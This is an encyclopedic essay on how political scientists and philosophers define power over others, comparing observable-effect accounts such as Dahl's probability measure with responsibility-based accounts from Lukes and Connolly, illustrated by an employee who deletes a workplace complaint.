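# Power over others: definitions by observable effect and by responsibility

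## The question and the terms it needs

In political science, sociology and philosophy, power over others is a relation in which one agent can affect what another agent does or may choose. States have such power over citizens, parents over small children, and employers over staff. Writers on the subject usually call the agent with power A and the agent subject to it B. Since the 1950s they have argued about what the relation consists in, and in particular about whether calling someone powerful just states a fact or also implies that the person is responsible for something.

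An employee, B, finds that her employer, A, has been leaving overtime out of her pay. She drafts a complaint, concludes that A would dismiss her for sending it, and deletes the draft. A has never threatened anyone and does not know that the draft existed. But B is right that he would have dismissed her if she had sent it.

Two colleagues who know all of this can still disagree on whether A exercised power over B. One says he did, because B wanted to complain and decided not to because of him. The other says he did not, because he took no action and B acted on her own prediction. More facts about the office will not settle the disagreement, and facts from outside it may widen it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) notes that United States laws protect workers only weakly against dismissal and that companies that break them face mild penalties. A third colleague might then say that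 the legislature put B in her position and A merely occupies his. A fourth might reply that A could have promised not to retaliate, and that his silence counts against him.

On an observable-conditions account of power over others, whether A has power over B depends on observable facts, such as a change in what B does, and not on any judgement of responsibility. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known example in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A responsibility account holds that A exercises power over B only if A is responsible for a restriction on B's choices. The political theorists Steven Lukes and William Connolly developed this view from 1974 on.

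### Power over and power to

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about, such as lifting a boulder, playing the piano or winning an election, whether or not it affects anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt in this tradition. Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to some future good, and Arendt defined it as the human ability to act in concert. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supported the same reading with etymology, since "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able".

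Theorists disagree about how "power over" relates to "power to". Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival conceptions. In one, all social power reduces to power over others, while in the other, the core notion is the power to effect outcomes. Several theorists, including Amy Allen and Lukes in his later work, treat power over as one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will on other people. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, considers the point more or less settled, arguing that power over someone that was not a power to do or obtain anything would not be power at all. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg disagree, holding that power over and power to are different concepts.

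Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues by contrast that 'power to' also depends on social relations, so the two are aspects of a single concept of social power. Even the example of lifting a boulder partly supports her, since a person can do it only where others are not disposed to stop him, as they might be if they owned it. Peter Morriss replied, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, that this interdependence is an important fact about people but not part of the concept, which remains the concept of an ability.

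Parietti also objects that nearly all the definitions on offer are circular. They take the form "A has power over B if A can get B to do such and such", and "can" already means "has the power to". He is right, but the circularity matters little here because the colleagues in B's office don't disagree about what an ability is. They disagree about which effects on B count and what part A must play in them, and a definition can help with both questions without explaining what an ability is.

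Having power over B means being able to affect B, and exercising that power means actually affecting B. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, illustrates the difference with John Stuart Mill. Victorian law gave Mill an arbitrary power over his wife. He deplored this power and may have refused to use it, but he still had it, because he could not get rid of it unless the law was reformed. Lukes adopted this usage in 2005, when he called power a potentiality that may never become actual. Morriss and the political scientist Keith Dowding use the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of recognising power only where someone visibly uses it.

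The distinction removes part of the disagreement about the complaint. Both colleagues can accept that A has power over B, since he can dismiss her and she needs the job. They still disagree about whether he exercised it on the afternoon she deleted the draft. This matters because an observer who counts only exercises of power, and thinks an exercise requires a visible act, will find the least power in the offices where staff are most afraid.

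### Causal and moral responsibility

"Responsible" has two senses that are easy to confuse. People are causally responsible for an outcome if they helped bring it about, and morally responsible for it if they owe a justification for it.

Abizadeh describes a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is then robbed by a thief. The robbery would not have happened if the wallet had stayed in his pocket, so the man is among its causes. Abizadeh argues that he plainly did not exercise power over the thief, so causing someone to do something is not enough to count as exercising power over them. The example also shows how much the two kinds of responsibility can differ, because the man is among the causes of the theft but owes nobody a justification for it.

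They do tend to occur together. As Abizadeh notes, people often hold someone morally responsible only if they believe he had a causal part in what happened. A's causal part in B's case is small but real, because he is disposed to dismiss people who complain, and she would have sent the letter if he were not. Whether he owes her a justification depends instead on what employers owe their employees.

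Someone who owes a justification may have a good one. Suppose B had fabricated her complaint to ruin a colleague, and dropped it because A dismisses people for false accusations. A has again restricted what she can do without unacceptable consequences for herself, but he can justify it. A person can therefore be responsible in this sense without being guilty, and a responsibility account of power does not imply that everyone who exercises power does wrong. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012) adds a further kind, political responsibility, which people may share for outcomes that many of them contribute to, even if none of them is at fault.

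### Weber and Russell

Two older definitions were the starting points for the later ones. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship is in a position to carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances might put someone in that position.

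The German word translated as "probability" is *Chance*. In *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, Anter concludes from this that power comes in degrees, with no sharp line between the powerful and the powerless. An employer who needs a works council's approval for every dismissal has less power over his staff than one who can dismiss them just by signing a letter, because he is less likely to get his way.

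The familiar English translation of Weber's definition of power has "despite resistance", which suggests that somebody must actually resist. Wallimann, Tatsis and Zito (1977), in *On Max Weber's Definition of Power*, went back to the German and translated the phrase as "even against resistance". On that wording, A has power if he could overcome resistance, whether or not anyone resists. B did not resist, so a reader who takes the familiar English literally might conclude that A had no power over her. On the German text he had a good deal, since he would have prevailed if she had sent the letter.

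Weber distinguished power from *Herrschaft*, which his translators render as "imperative control" and Anter calls rulership. He defined *Herrschaft* as the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. An employer who gives instructions about the work exercises *Herrschaft*, even though the worker entered the contract freely. A monopolist who can dictate terms to his customers has power over them but, on that ground alone, no *Herrschaft*. B's silence is also a case of power without *Herrschaft*, because nobody ordered her to keep quiet. Weber did little more with the concept of power, which he thought "sociologically amorphous", and built his theory on *Herrschaft* instead.

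Anter also reads Weber as holding that power arises from action and stays bound to it, so nobody can properly be said to possess it. Weber's definition hardly supports this, because someone can "be in a position" to carry out their will for years without acting. The definition better supports Anter's claim that Weber's theory of power contains nothing normative. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) remarks that people tend to equate power with its malign form in everyday speech, but Weber's wording doesn't justify this. A doctor who gets a reluctant patient to take medicine meets the definition as well as a tyrant does.

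In *Power*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". He therefore treated power as a quantity. If one man achieves everything that another man with similar desires achieves, and more, the first has more power. Russell saw no exact way to compare people who satisfy different desires. If two artists both want to paint well and be rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, there is no way to tell which has more power. He still thought it roughly true that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

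This definition does not mention other people, so producing a good painting satisfies it. It defines power to, and must be restricted to effects on others before it can define power over. Read literally, it also covers only the exercise of power, since the effect must already have been produced. Finally, it makes A's power depend on what A intended. B's silence is an intended effect if A dismissed earlier complainers to keep the rest quiet, but not if A is merely bad-tempered and never thinks about complaints, even though B's situation and fear are the same in both cases.

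Abizadeh thinks that counting only intended effects is too narrow. His main example is a film mogul who uses his hold over careers to coerce women into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgement on set, and years later he goes to prison. The mogul intended neither result, but Abizadeh counts the deference, and not the imprisonment, as an exercise of his power. The mogul liked the deference, and his liking it was part of a general wish to subordinate women that also explains what he set out to do. So instead of requiring that the agent intend the outcome, Abizadeh requires that the agent favour it and that this attitude be suitably linked to the intention he acted on. Abizadeh also describes a prime minister who acts from duty or habit and cannot foresee what will follow. If only intended effects counted, her office would give her no power over those consequences,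 which he finds absurd.

The mogul is a convincing counterexample to Russell, but Abizadeh's repair still ties power to what the powerful would like. An employer might be glad to hear complaints, yet never have corrected a rumour that he dismisses people for making them. His staff would keep silent, though he would not welcome it. He exercises no power on Russell's definition or on Abizadeh's, and it is hard to see how he could on Weber's, since the silence is no part of his will. Lukes can count this as power. In the dialogue with Hayward, he insists that power can have unintended effects and that these may result from a failure to act, because people do hold agents responsible for such things.

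### What a definition is for

Hayward and Lukes take up Morriss's answer to the question of why anyone needs a concept of power. He names three kinds of context. In practical contexts, people want to know what they and others can do; the political theorist Brian Barry remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, they want to know whom to blame for an outcome or, Lukes adds, whom to praise. In evaluative contexts, they judge a whole society by how far it frees its citizens from the power of others and how far it enables them to meet their own needs.

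B's case includes all of these. While she hesitates over the draft, she needs to predict how likely A is to dismiss her. She would lose the income she needs for rent whether or not he was to blame. An observable-conditions account, or Weber's definition in terms of probability, suits that purpose. If a friend later asks whether A wronged her, a probability doesn't answer the question, and a responsibility account comes closer.

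Someone comparing the labour law of two countries wants to know how many employees keep quiet and what would change that, and is less interested in A as a person. Lukes and Hayward disagree about such cases. Lukes reserves the word "power" for agents who could have made a difference and are therefore accountable. Hayward objects that this leaves out constraints that no identifiable person is accountable for, even though people made them and could remedy them.

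The choice can also affect the remedy. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* (2022) contrasts the view of power as a relation with the view of it as a resource, like money or food. Taking some power from those who have most can correct an unfair distribution if power is a resource, but is less likely to work if it is a relation. Cutting A's salary would redistribute a resource but leave B as frightened as before, whereas giving B a secure right to complain would change the relation.

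Dowding told the magazine New Philosopher that a scholar may adopt a definition for one analysis without claiming that it holds everywhere, and that physicists defined energy only after studying the phenomena. Parietti blames the lack of a sound definition on this habit of building concepts to serve some further end. He also warns against confusing the conditions we use to detect power with what power is. A change in B's behaviour may be good evidence that A has power over her, as a fever is good evidence of an infection, but still fail as a definition of power.

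Lukes and Haglund object on other grounds. They reject the hope that people with opposed moral and political views could share one analysis of who holds power, because they think every conception of power is loaded with values. Their main example is Dowding's own theory, which separates power from luck and warns against the "blame fallacy", the inference that if some people are powerless, others must be holding them down. On this theory, if B dare not complain because jobs are scarce, and A did not cause the scarcity, then A is merely lucky to have a quiet staff. Lukes and Haglund answer that calling such advantages luck takes them out of politics, even though laws and institutions that people chose and could change do much to sustain them.

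That is a strong point about how a definition draws attention to some questions and away from others, but it is weaker support for the claim that agreement is impossible. People with strongly opposed politics can temporarily adopt Weber's definition, apply it to B and her employer, and reach the same estimate of what would have happened if she had sent the letter. They are much less likely to agree on whether A is responsible for her silence, and on a responsibility account they must settle that before they can say whether he exercised power at all.

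## 1953 to 1981: power defined by what can be observed

In the 1950s a group of American political scientists tried to define power so that researchers could measure it. Robert Dahl, the most influential of them, published *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) with the economist Charles Lindblom. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the book already dealt with bargaining, indirect control and control of the agenda. Four years later, in *The Concept of Power*, Dahl looked for the one idea behind words such as power, influence, control and authority.

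Dahl began with two scenes. In one, a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. In the other, a policeman at a junction orders drivers to turn, and they do, though they would otherwise have gone straight ahead. Dahl concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

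He thought it true but not very useful to say that the President has power over Congress. A fuller statement would give the base, means, scope, and amount of that power. The base is the resources the President can draw on, such as patronage or the veto. The means are the ways he uses them, such as promising someone a judgeship, and the scope is the range of responses he can get.

### Dahl's measure

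The amount is a difference between two probabilities. Let w be something A might do and x something B might do. Then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

where M stands for *Macht*, the German for power. Suppose a shop manager wants a clerk to come in on Saturday to count stock. If she asks him, the probability that he comes is 0.8. If she doesn't, it is 0.3, because he sometimes comes in for the overtime. Her power over him with respect to Saturday work, by means of asking, is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Now suppose he is saving for a car and would come with a probability of 0.8 whether she asked or not. M is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, although he turns up just as often when she asks. An observer who counts only how often people do what A asks cannot tell these cases apart.

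Dahl gives the example of a student called Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him on the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. The teacher, the student and the book are the same in both cases, so A's power over B varies with the means A uses.

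M would also be 0.98 if Dahl had got Jones to read the book by describing it well, because M measures only how far B's behaviour depends on what A does. It doesn't reflect whether A frightened, persuaded or paid B, or whether a teacher may fairly fail a student for skipping holiday reading. Lukes later found the measure inadequate for that reason.

M can also be negative. Dahl imagines that whenever he asks his son to stay home on Saturday and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would have stayed home if Dahl hadn't asked. The probability that the son stays home is 0 if Dahl asks and 1 if he doesn't, so M is −1, its lowest possible value. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, observed that A still has influence in such a case, because once A knows how B reacts, he can order the opposite of what he wants. A's act makes no difference only when M is zero.

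The father did not intend to send his son swimming. Dahl states that M does not depend on A's intentions, so his definition differs from Russell's. Baldwin doubts that the verbal definition is so broad, because "getting" a congressman to support a bill ordinarily means doing it on purpose. Baldwin is right about the English verb, but Dahl offered the formula as the more exact statement, and it contains no term for purpose.

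He added that A's act must come before B's response and that the two must be connected in some way. The order of events can change how powerful someone looks. A company president whose senior staff comply at once with each policy he announces looks powerful, but much less so if the head of sales proposed each policy to him beforehand.

The condition about timing makes the formula hard to apply to the employee who deletes her complaint, because her employer has done nothing that could count as w. A researcher could choose an earlier act, such as the dismissal of someone who complained last year, and estimate what B would have done without it. But if A has never dismissed anyone, and B has just judged his character correctly, the formula cannot be applied.

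Comparing the power of different people is harder still. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination they would rather have missed, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought the question of which had more power had no answer, because no valid scale combines the number of people affected, the range of things they do and the change in probability. Comparison is easy only when everything but the change in probability is equal. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that two-thirds of Democratic senators will back the President on federal aid to education. Nothing Dahl does will alter that chance, but if Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, puts all his skill behind the measure, it may rise to 0.8. Johnson then has more power over the senators on that subject than Dahl does.

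Riker compared Dahl's measure with four other definitions from the same period and found at least four distinct meanings among the five. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had defined a voter's power as the chance that the voter's vote completes a winning majority. If three people have equal chances of deciding the outcome and cannot influence one another, each has a third of the power under the Shapley–Shubik definition and none under Dahl's. The sociologist Georg Karlsson defined A's power over B as the difference between the best and the worst outcome for B that A can bring about. An employer who can dismiss people at will has considerable power in this sense even before he acts, so Karlsson's definition fits the deleted complaint better than M does. Riker saw no hope that a more general formula would reconcile all five definitions.

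### Ranking the senators

Dahl and two colleagues applied the idea to the thirty-four United States senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They ranked the senators' power separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl explains why this separation matters, using the example of a researcher who had asked leaders in a Southern city which ten people they would choose to decide on a project, without specifying the kind. The answers suggested a small group at the top of a pyramid of power, but they could not show whether the same people prevailed on taxes, schools and new industry.

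Ideally the researchers would have known the probability that the Senate passes a bill when a given senator works for it (p1), when he works against it (p2) and when he does nothing (p3). His power when he works for a bill is p1 − p3, and his power when he works against one is p3 − p2. These add up to p1 − p2, so p3 isn't needed to calculate the sum. This is convenient because a recorded vote is always for or against.

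They also needed to know what each senator had done before the vote, but nobody had kept a systematic record, so they took his vote as a sign of what he had worked for. Then they compared senators in pairs. Senator George, for instance, ranks above Senator Knowland if the Senate is more likely to pass a bill that George supports and Knowland opposes than one that Knowland supports and George opposes. They tabulated 158 of the 561 possible pairs for foreign policy and 206 for tax. George was in the top group on both subjects, while Senator McCarran was in the top group on tax and the bottom group on foreign policy. Dahl found the results roughly consistent with what people generally knew about the Senate.

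Dahl then explained how the method could go badly wrong. A senator might take no position beforehand, guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If he always guesses correctly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against. He gets the highest possible score, 1 − 0 = 1, without influencing anyone. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon, and he called a senator who copies one powerful colleague a satellite. If Senator Hoey had always followed George, which Dahl did not claim, Hoey would have ranked as high as George without influencing him.

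Dahl considered this a fault in the data, not the concept. Anyone who could watch the senators before the vote would count the chameleon as doing nothing and exclude his votes. But such observations are rarely available even for the Senate, whose work is unusually visible, and Dahl doubted that other institutions would offer better ones. He ends with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes replacing the single concept with separate measures. A "conceptual" theorist replies that researchers need the concept to see what is wrong with their measures.

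The chameleon is also a problem for the concept. Dahl remarks that the Senate has power over such a senator, which seems right. But the majority need not have done anything to him, since he adjusted to votes that his colleagues had not yet cast. If A's act must precede B's response, the Senate has no power over the chameleon, for the same reason that the employer has none over the woman who deletes her draft. Dahl had also said that he would avoid the question of whether power is a kind of causation, but it is hard to explain why the Senate has power over the chameleon, and not the chameleon over the Senate, without asking who caused whose vote.

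### The costs of using power and of refusing

M is the same whether an employer gets his way by sending an email or by doubling everybody's pay. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure must also include what each side stands to lose. The cost of A's power over B is what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its strength is what B would lose by refusing.

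Two shop managers might each raise the chance that a clerk comes in on Saturday from 0.3 to 0.8. One pays a bonus of 100 dollars, and a clerk who refuses loses only the bonus. The other threatens to fire anyone who stays away. M is 0.5 in both shops, but the manager who threatens has much stronger power. Her threat costs her nothing as long as the clerks come in, but each time one stays away, she has to find and train a replacement or let everyone see that she was bluffing.

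Clerks can sometimes put pressure on managers too, for instance by threatening to resign before Christmas. Harsanyi used game theory to develop a different measure of strength for such situations, and he extended the approach to larger groups in *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962).

Scholars disagreed about how much this changed. Riker left the costs out of his comparison because he thought they did not affect the basic theory. Baldwin writes that Dahl made a point of using an appendix to his next book to draw attention to Harsanyi's forthcoming articles, and complains that later writers on power neglected them. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with removing much of the ambiguity from the theory of social power. They also write that only sociologists had studied the subject before him, which overlooks Dahl.

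The costs help with the deleted complaint, because an observer can estimate the wages B would lose by sending it and the overtime pay she might recover, even though she never sends it. But some of what she would lose has little to do with A. If she is dismissed when jobs are plentiful, she loses a few weeks' pay, but if there are no jobs, she may lose her home. A's power over her therefore grows in a recession without any act of his. Harsanyi's measure includes this increase but leaves open whether A should be held responsible for it.

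### Issues that never come up

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in the city of New Haven. He judged the most influential people to be those who most often got their proposals through. They were different people in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses people who prevent a question from arising. A may openly take part in a decision that harms B, but may also uphold values and rules of procedure that keep an awkward issue out of public debate. Where A is most successful at this, nobody decides the issue, so a researcher who studies decisions has nothing to observe. Suppose a staff committee may discuss only what management puts on its agenda, and management never includes unpaid overtime. The minutes will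 contain no proposal about overtime and no veto of one, and someone who reads them may well conclude that the staff are content.

Some of their evidence came from Dahl's own book. The Citizens Action Commission in New Haven neither made proposals of its own nor vetoed those of the mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl inferred that the commission had virtually no power, although he noted that Lee was good at estimating what it would support or reject. *Two Faces of Power* points out that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose, which would leave the same record of proposals and vetoes. People with that kind of power may not even know that they dominate anyone, because nobody has seriously challenged them.

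This objection to counting successful proposals and vetoes is sound, but it is less clear that it damages Dahl's definition. Baldwin points out that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article and that they attack only one of the six measures of influence used in *Who Governs?*. Dahl's formula can describe control of an agenda. Let w be management's adoption of a rule that it alone chooses the agenda, and x the committee's failure to discuss overtime. If 90 per cent of committees with such a rule fail to discuss overtime, and 20 per cent of similar committees without one, M is 0.7. To find the 20 per cent, a researcher would have to look at other committees, or at the same committee under different rules, because the minutes of the committee under study don't contain it.

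The mayor's case is harder to describe this way, because the commission may have adopted no rule and taken no step. Bachrach and Baratz's next paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), doesn't resolve this difficulty. It calls the practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making" and proposes a stricter definition of power than Dahl's. Under this definition, A has power over B only if they are in conflict and B complies with A's wishes for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing.

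Their illustration is a sentry who orders approaching men to halt or be shot. One man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. The sentry has no power over him, since he would have stopped for an unarmed guard too. A saboteur ignores the order and the sentry kills him. This is force, not power, because the saboteur did not comply. Another man wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. They argue that this man has power over the sentry, who would face imprisonment and dishonour if he failed to fire.

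Dahl's measure gives a different result for the trained soldier. He would have kept walking if nobody had shouted, so the order has a high M and only the gun has an M of zero. On the stricter definition, whether the sentry has power depends on why the soldier stopped. An observer cannot tell that from the soldier's movements, but might ask him or see what he does when the sentry has no gun.

Bachrach and Baratz also require clear communication. A sentry who gives an order to a deaf man has no power over him at that moment. Strictly applied, this condition means that an employer who has never mentioned complaints has no power over the employee, and that the commission had none over Mayor Lee if it never told him what it would oppose. The 1963 definition therefore excludes the kind of case that Bachrach and Baratz had used against Dahl in 1962. They discuss what the political scientist Carl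 Friedrich had called the "rule of anticipated reactions", but chiefly to warn against seeing power where there is none. A President whose bills all pass may be sending Congress only bills that it already likes. They add that B may also give way because he misjudges someone who never intended to punish him.

### Preferences as causes

Jack Nagel, a student of Dahl's, included anticipated reactions in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) by defining power in terms of preferences: A has power over an outcome when A's preferences about it cause it. Dahl added A's preferences to his own definition in the 1976 edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis*. Baldwin reports Dahl's explanation that this made it easier to take account of Friedrich's rule.

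Under this definition, A has power over an outcome if it would have been different had A wanted something else, even if A does nothing. B deletes her complaint because she knows her employer does not want complaints. If he had welcomed them, she would have sent it, so his preference is one of the causes of her silence. The chameleon votes for a bill because the majority want it, and would have voted against it if they had opposed it, but their votes do not depend on what he wants. Whether the Citizens Action Commission had power over Lee depends on whether he would have made different proposals to a commission with different views. Evidence of this might come from his early drafts or his staff, but not from a list of vetoes.

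Brian Barry defines power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. This definition, which Lukes and Haglund quote, is similar but still refers to something A does. How often A gets what he wants also depends on what would have happened without his intervention. A senator who happens to share the majority's opinions therefore gets everything he wants without having any power. Nagel can agree about that senator, because the majority would have voted the same way whatever the senator wanted.

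Nagel's definition is too broad, however. A woman who brings a friend coffee because she knows he likes it is acting on his preferences, but few people would say he has power over her. Harsanyi's cost of refusing can distinguish her case from the employee's, since she would lose little by not bringing the coffee. Nagel's definition also excludes the employer whose staff keep quiet, against his wishes, because of a rumour he never corrected.

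Preferences are also harder to observe than votes. An observer who infers A's preferences from outcomes will always find A powerful, so he needs separate evidence of what A wants, such as what A told his family or did in an earlier job. It is easy to imagine finding such evidence for one employer, but it is much harder to get for a commission whose members never had to say what they would have opposed.

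### Prevention and punishment

The philosopher Felix Oppenheim also wanted to define power without moral judgement, but in terms of B's freedom rather than changes in B's behaviour. He discussed such definitions in *Political Concepts* (1981) and in a 2004 article, from which Zaaiman reconstructs his account in *Power and freedom* (2021). On this account, A has power over B when A makes B unfree to do x, either by preventing it, so that B would fail if he tried, or by making it punishable, so that A would punish B for doing it.

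Oppenheim gives the example of taxation, where saying that people are unfree to withhold their taxes describes their situation quite well, but saying that they are free to pay them tells us very little. For him, B is socially free with respect to x only if nobody makes B unfree to do x or unfree not to do it. Social freedom concerns relations between people, so a road blocked by snow does not make B socially unfree. Zaaiman complains that Oppenheim does not keep to this consistently, because he brings impersonal factors and institutions back in when he discusses choice and punishment.

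Both parts of the definition concern what would happen if B did x, so they can apply even if B never does it. An employer whose mail server would block any message to the labour inspectorate has prevented such complaints, even if nobody writes one. An employer who would dismiss anyone who sent a complaint has made complaining punishable. A therefore has power over the woman with the draft, even though he has threatened nobody and she has sent nothing.

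Oppenheim was concerned with punishment that A carries out, not with the threat of it, so an employer who threatens to dismiss staff who complain, but never would, has not made them unfree, however frightened they are. On Dahl's measure, the same bluff gives the employer a great deal of power if it keeps them quiet. Ian Carter later took up the questions of whether threats restrict freedom and whether they count as power.

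In 2005, Ruth Zimmerling criticized the part of Oppenheim's definition about punishment. In her counterexample, as Zaaiman reports it, a man never wants to do x, so he never does it, is never punished, and does not know that A would punish him for doing it. Suppose a landlord would evict any tenant who kept a parrot but has told no one, and one of his tenants dislikes birds. The tenant always does as he likes, so Zimmerling would call him perfectly free, but Oppenheim has to say that he is unfree to keep a parrot and that the landlord has power over him.

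Zimmerling makes the same point about people who do x. One tenant buys a parrot without knowing the risk and loses his flat. Another knows the risk and buys one anyway. She holds that both were free to buy a parrot, since both did, and that the landlord had no power over them because he could not control what they did.

These two cases show that willingness to punish people differs from control over their behaviour. The landlord's ability to evict the tenant still gives him a great deal of power over what happens to the tenant, but not over what the tenant does.

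The tenant who dislikes birds is a less convincing example. The landlord has not exercised power over him with respect to parrots, but it is natural to say that he has it, as Mill had over his wife. The landlord could announce his policy tomorrow, and the tenant's tastes might change. Besides, if A's power disappeared whenever B lost interest in x, B could escape anyone's power simply by ceasing to want whatever that person would punish. So the example counts against Oppenheim's definition if it is about exercising power, but much less if it is about having power.

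Zimmerling also objected that no human act is enough by itself to bring about punishment. The landlord may never hear the parrot, or he may relent. Since punishment doesn't follow every time B does x, she concluded that punishability must mean that punishment *ought* to follow, under a system of norms that gives A authority over B. Oppenheim could instead borrow from Dahl and treat punishability as a matter of probability. If keeping a parrot raises a tenant's chance of eviction from 1 per cent to 70 per cent, the landlord has made it punishable to a considerable degree, whether or not the tenant ought to be evicted.

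Her correction distinguishes three things that A may control. If A controls the facts, x is strictly impossible for B, as when the server blocks the message. If A controls B's preferences, B can still do x, but it no longer seems worth doing, so it is impossible in practice. The deleted complaint is an example, because B could have pressed "send" but didn't for fear of dismissal. If A controls the norms, a rule forbids x, whether or not B is able or inclined to do it. For example, a contract might forbid staff to discuss their pay, including those who would never mention it anyway.

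The scheme improves on Oppenheim's because it separates a penalty that B fears from a rule that merely applies to B. But its account of norms fits badly with Zimmerling's own counterexample. She denied that A has power over a man whose behaviour the penalty does not affect. A rule in a staff handbook that nobody reads does not affect anyone's behaviour either, yet on her scheme an employer who can make such a rule has power over his staff. She could answer that he has normative power but not the other two kinds, but Oppenheim could say much the same about the landlord, who has the means to punish his tenant and has had no occasion to use them.

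Zaaiman's conclusion that Oppenheim's difficulties "can only be overcome by introducing a normative perspective" is true only in a limited sense. An observer can establish that a contract forbids employees to discuss their pay without believing that it should. An observable-conditions account could therefore still include power over norms. The observer would need a normative perspective only to decide whether the employer had any right to make the rule or owes the staff a justification for it.

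## 1974 to 1987: power tied to responsibility

An observer can apply Oppenheim's definition without asking whether an employer owes his staff a justification for the penalties they fear. In 1974 two political theorists argued that such questions are part of the concept of power. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View*, claimed that the point of locating power is to fix responsibility for its consequences. William Connolly, in *The Terms of Political Discourse*, made responsibility a condition of exercising power.

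### Lukes's three dimensions

Lukes sorts the earlier work into two views of power and adds a third. Researchers with a one-dimensional view look at who wins when people openly disagree about a decision, as Dahl did in New Haven. Those with a two-dimensional view, such as Bachrach and Baratz, also look at who keeps issues off the agenda. Lukes's third dimension is the shaping of what people want and believe, so that they accept their position and have no complaint.

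Suppose an employer overrules a staff committee that has voted for paid overtime. This is power in the first dimension. If he instead keeps overtime off the committee's agenda, an observer needs the second dimension to see his power. In another firm, new staff learn from their first day that only lazy people count their hours. Nobody there thinks unpaid overtime is wrong, so staff never draft, propose or vote for a change that the employer would have to block.

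Bachrach and Baratz had stopped short of this last case. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), after much criticism, they held that an observer who finds no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. They added that perhaps only a philosopher could take this question further. Lukes objected that this excludes manipulated agreement by definition. He thought getting people to want what you want them to want was the supreme exercise of power, and that it happens in ordinary ways, through schooling, the mass media and control of information.

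In 1974, Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He thought that all three views of power shared this definition but differed over what interests are. On the one-dimensional view, they are the policy preferences people express in politics. On the two-dimensional view, they also include grievances that never reach politics. Lukes's own view adds "real interests", meaning what B would choose with a fair degree of autonomy and, in particular, free of A's power. B decides what these are, so A cannot claim to know them better.

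Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, had already objected to this sort of inquiry. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and he thought that outsiders should not decide which of them mattered if the residents did not care about them. Raymond Wolfinger argued that if a theory predicts that people left to themselves would complain, and they don't, then either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

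Lukes replied that any claim that A has exercised power over B, including Dahl's claims, implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. When A and B openly want different things and A prevails, the conflict shows what B would have done. When there is no conflict, the researcher has to find other evidence of what B would have done and identify how A prevented it.

Evidence of whether people accept a hierarchy can come from what they do when control over them weakens or a way out appears. In India, the sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes had often risen within a generation or two by adopting the diet and rites of the Brahmins, although this was forbidden in theory. Lukes admits that people who climb a hierarchy may still believe in it. He gives more weight to the many Untouchables who left Hinduism for religions that preached equality, as when large numbers became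 Buddhists under B. R. Ambedkar in 1956.

Evidence like this resolves only half of Wolfinger's dilemma. Suppose a new owner takes over the firm where nobody counts their hours and says he would welcome requests for overtime pay. If half the staff ask for it within a month, they probably hadn't been silent out of contentment. But the requests don't show whether the old owner, their colleagues or the shortage of other jobs had kept them silent.

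### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes found a case that meets both requirements in Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution much later than others. He compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

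US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the town had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. According to Crenson, people in Gary long avoided raising the issue of air pollution because of how they expected US Steel to react. The company later frustrated attempts to raise it and influenced the final content of the ordinance, though it seldom intervened directly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing one way or the other. He thought an open fight might have accomplished something.

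Crenson then tested his findings through interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, but the correlations were rather low. The highest was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40. Even at 0.40, one variable accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the other. Lukes concedes in a note that these figures support Crenson's hypotheses only weakly.

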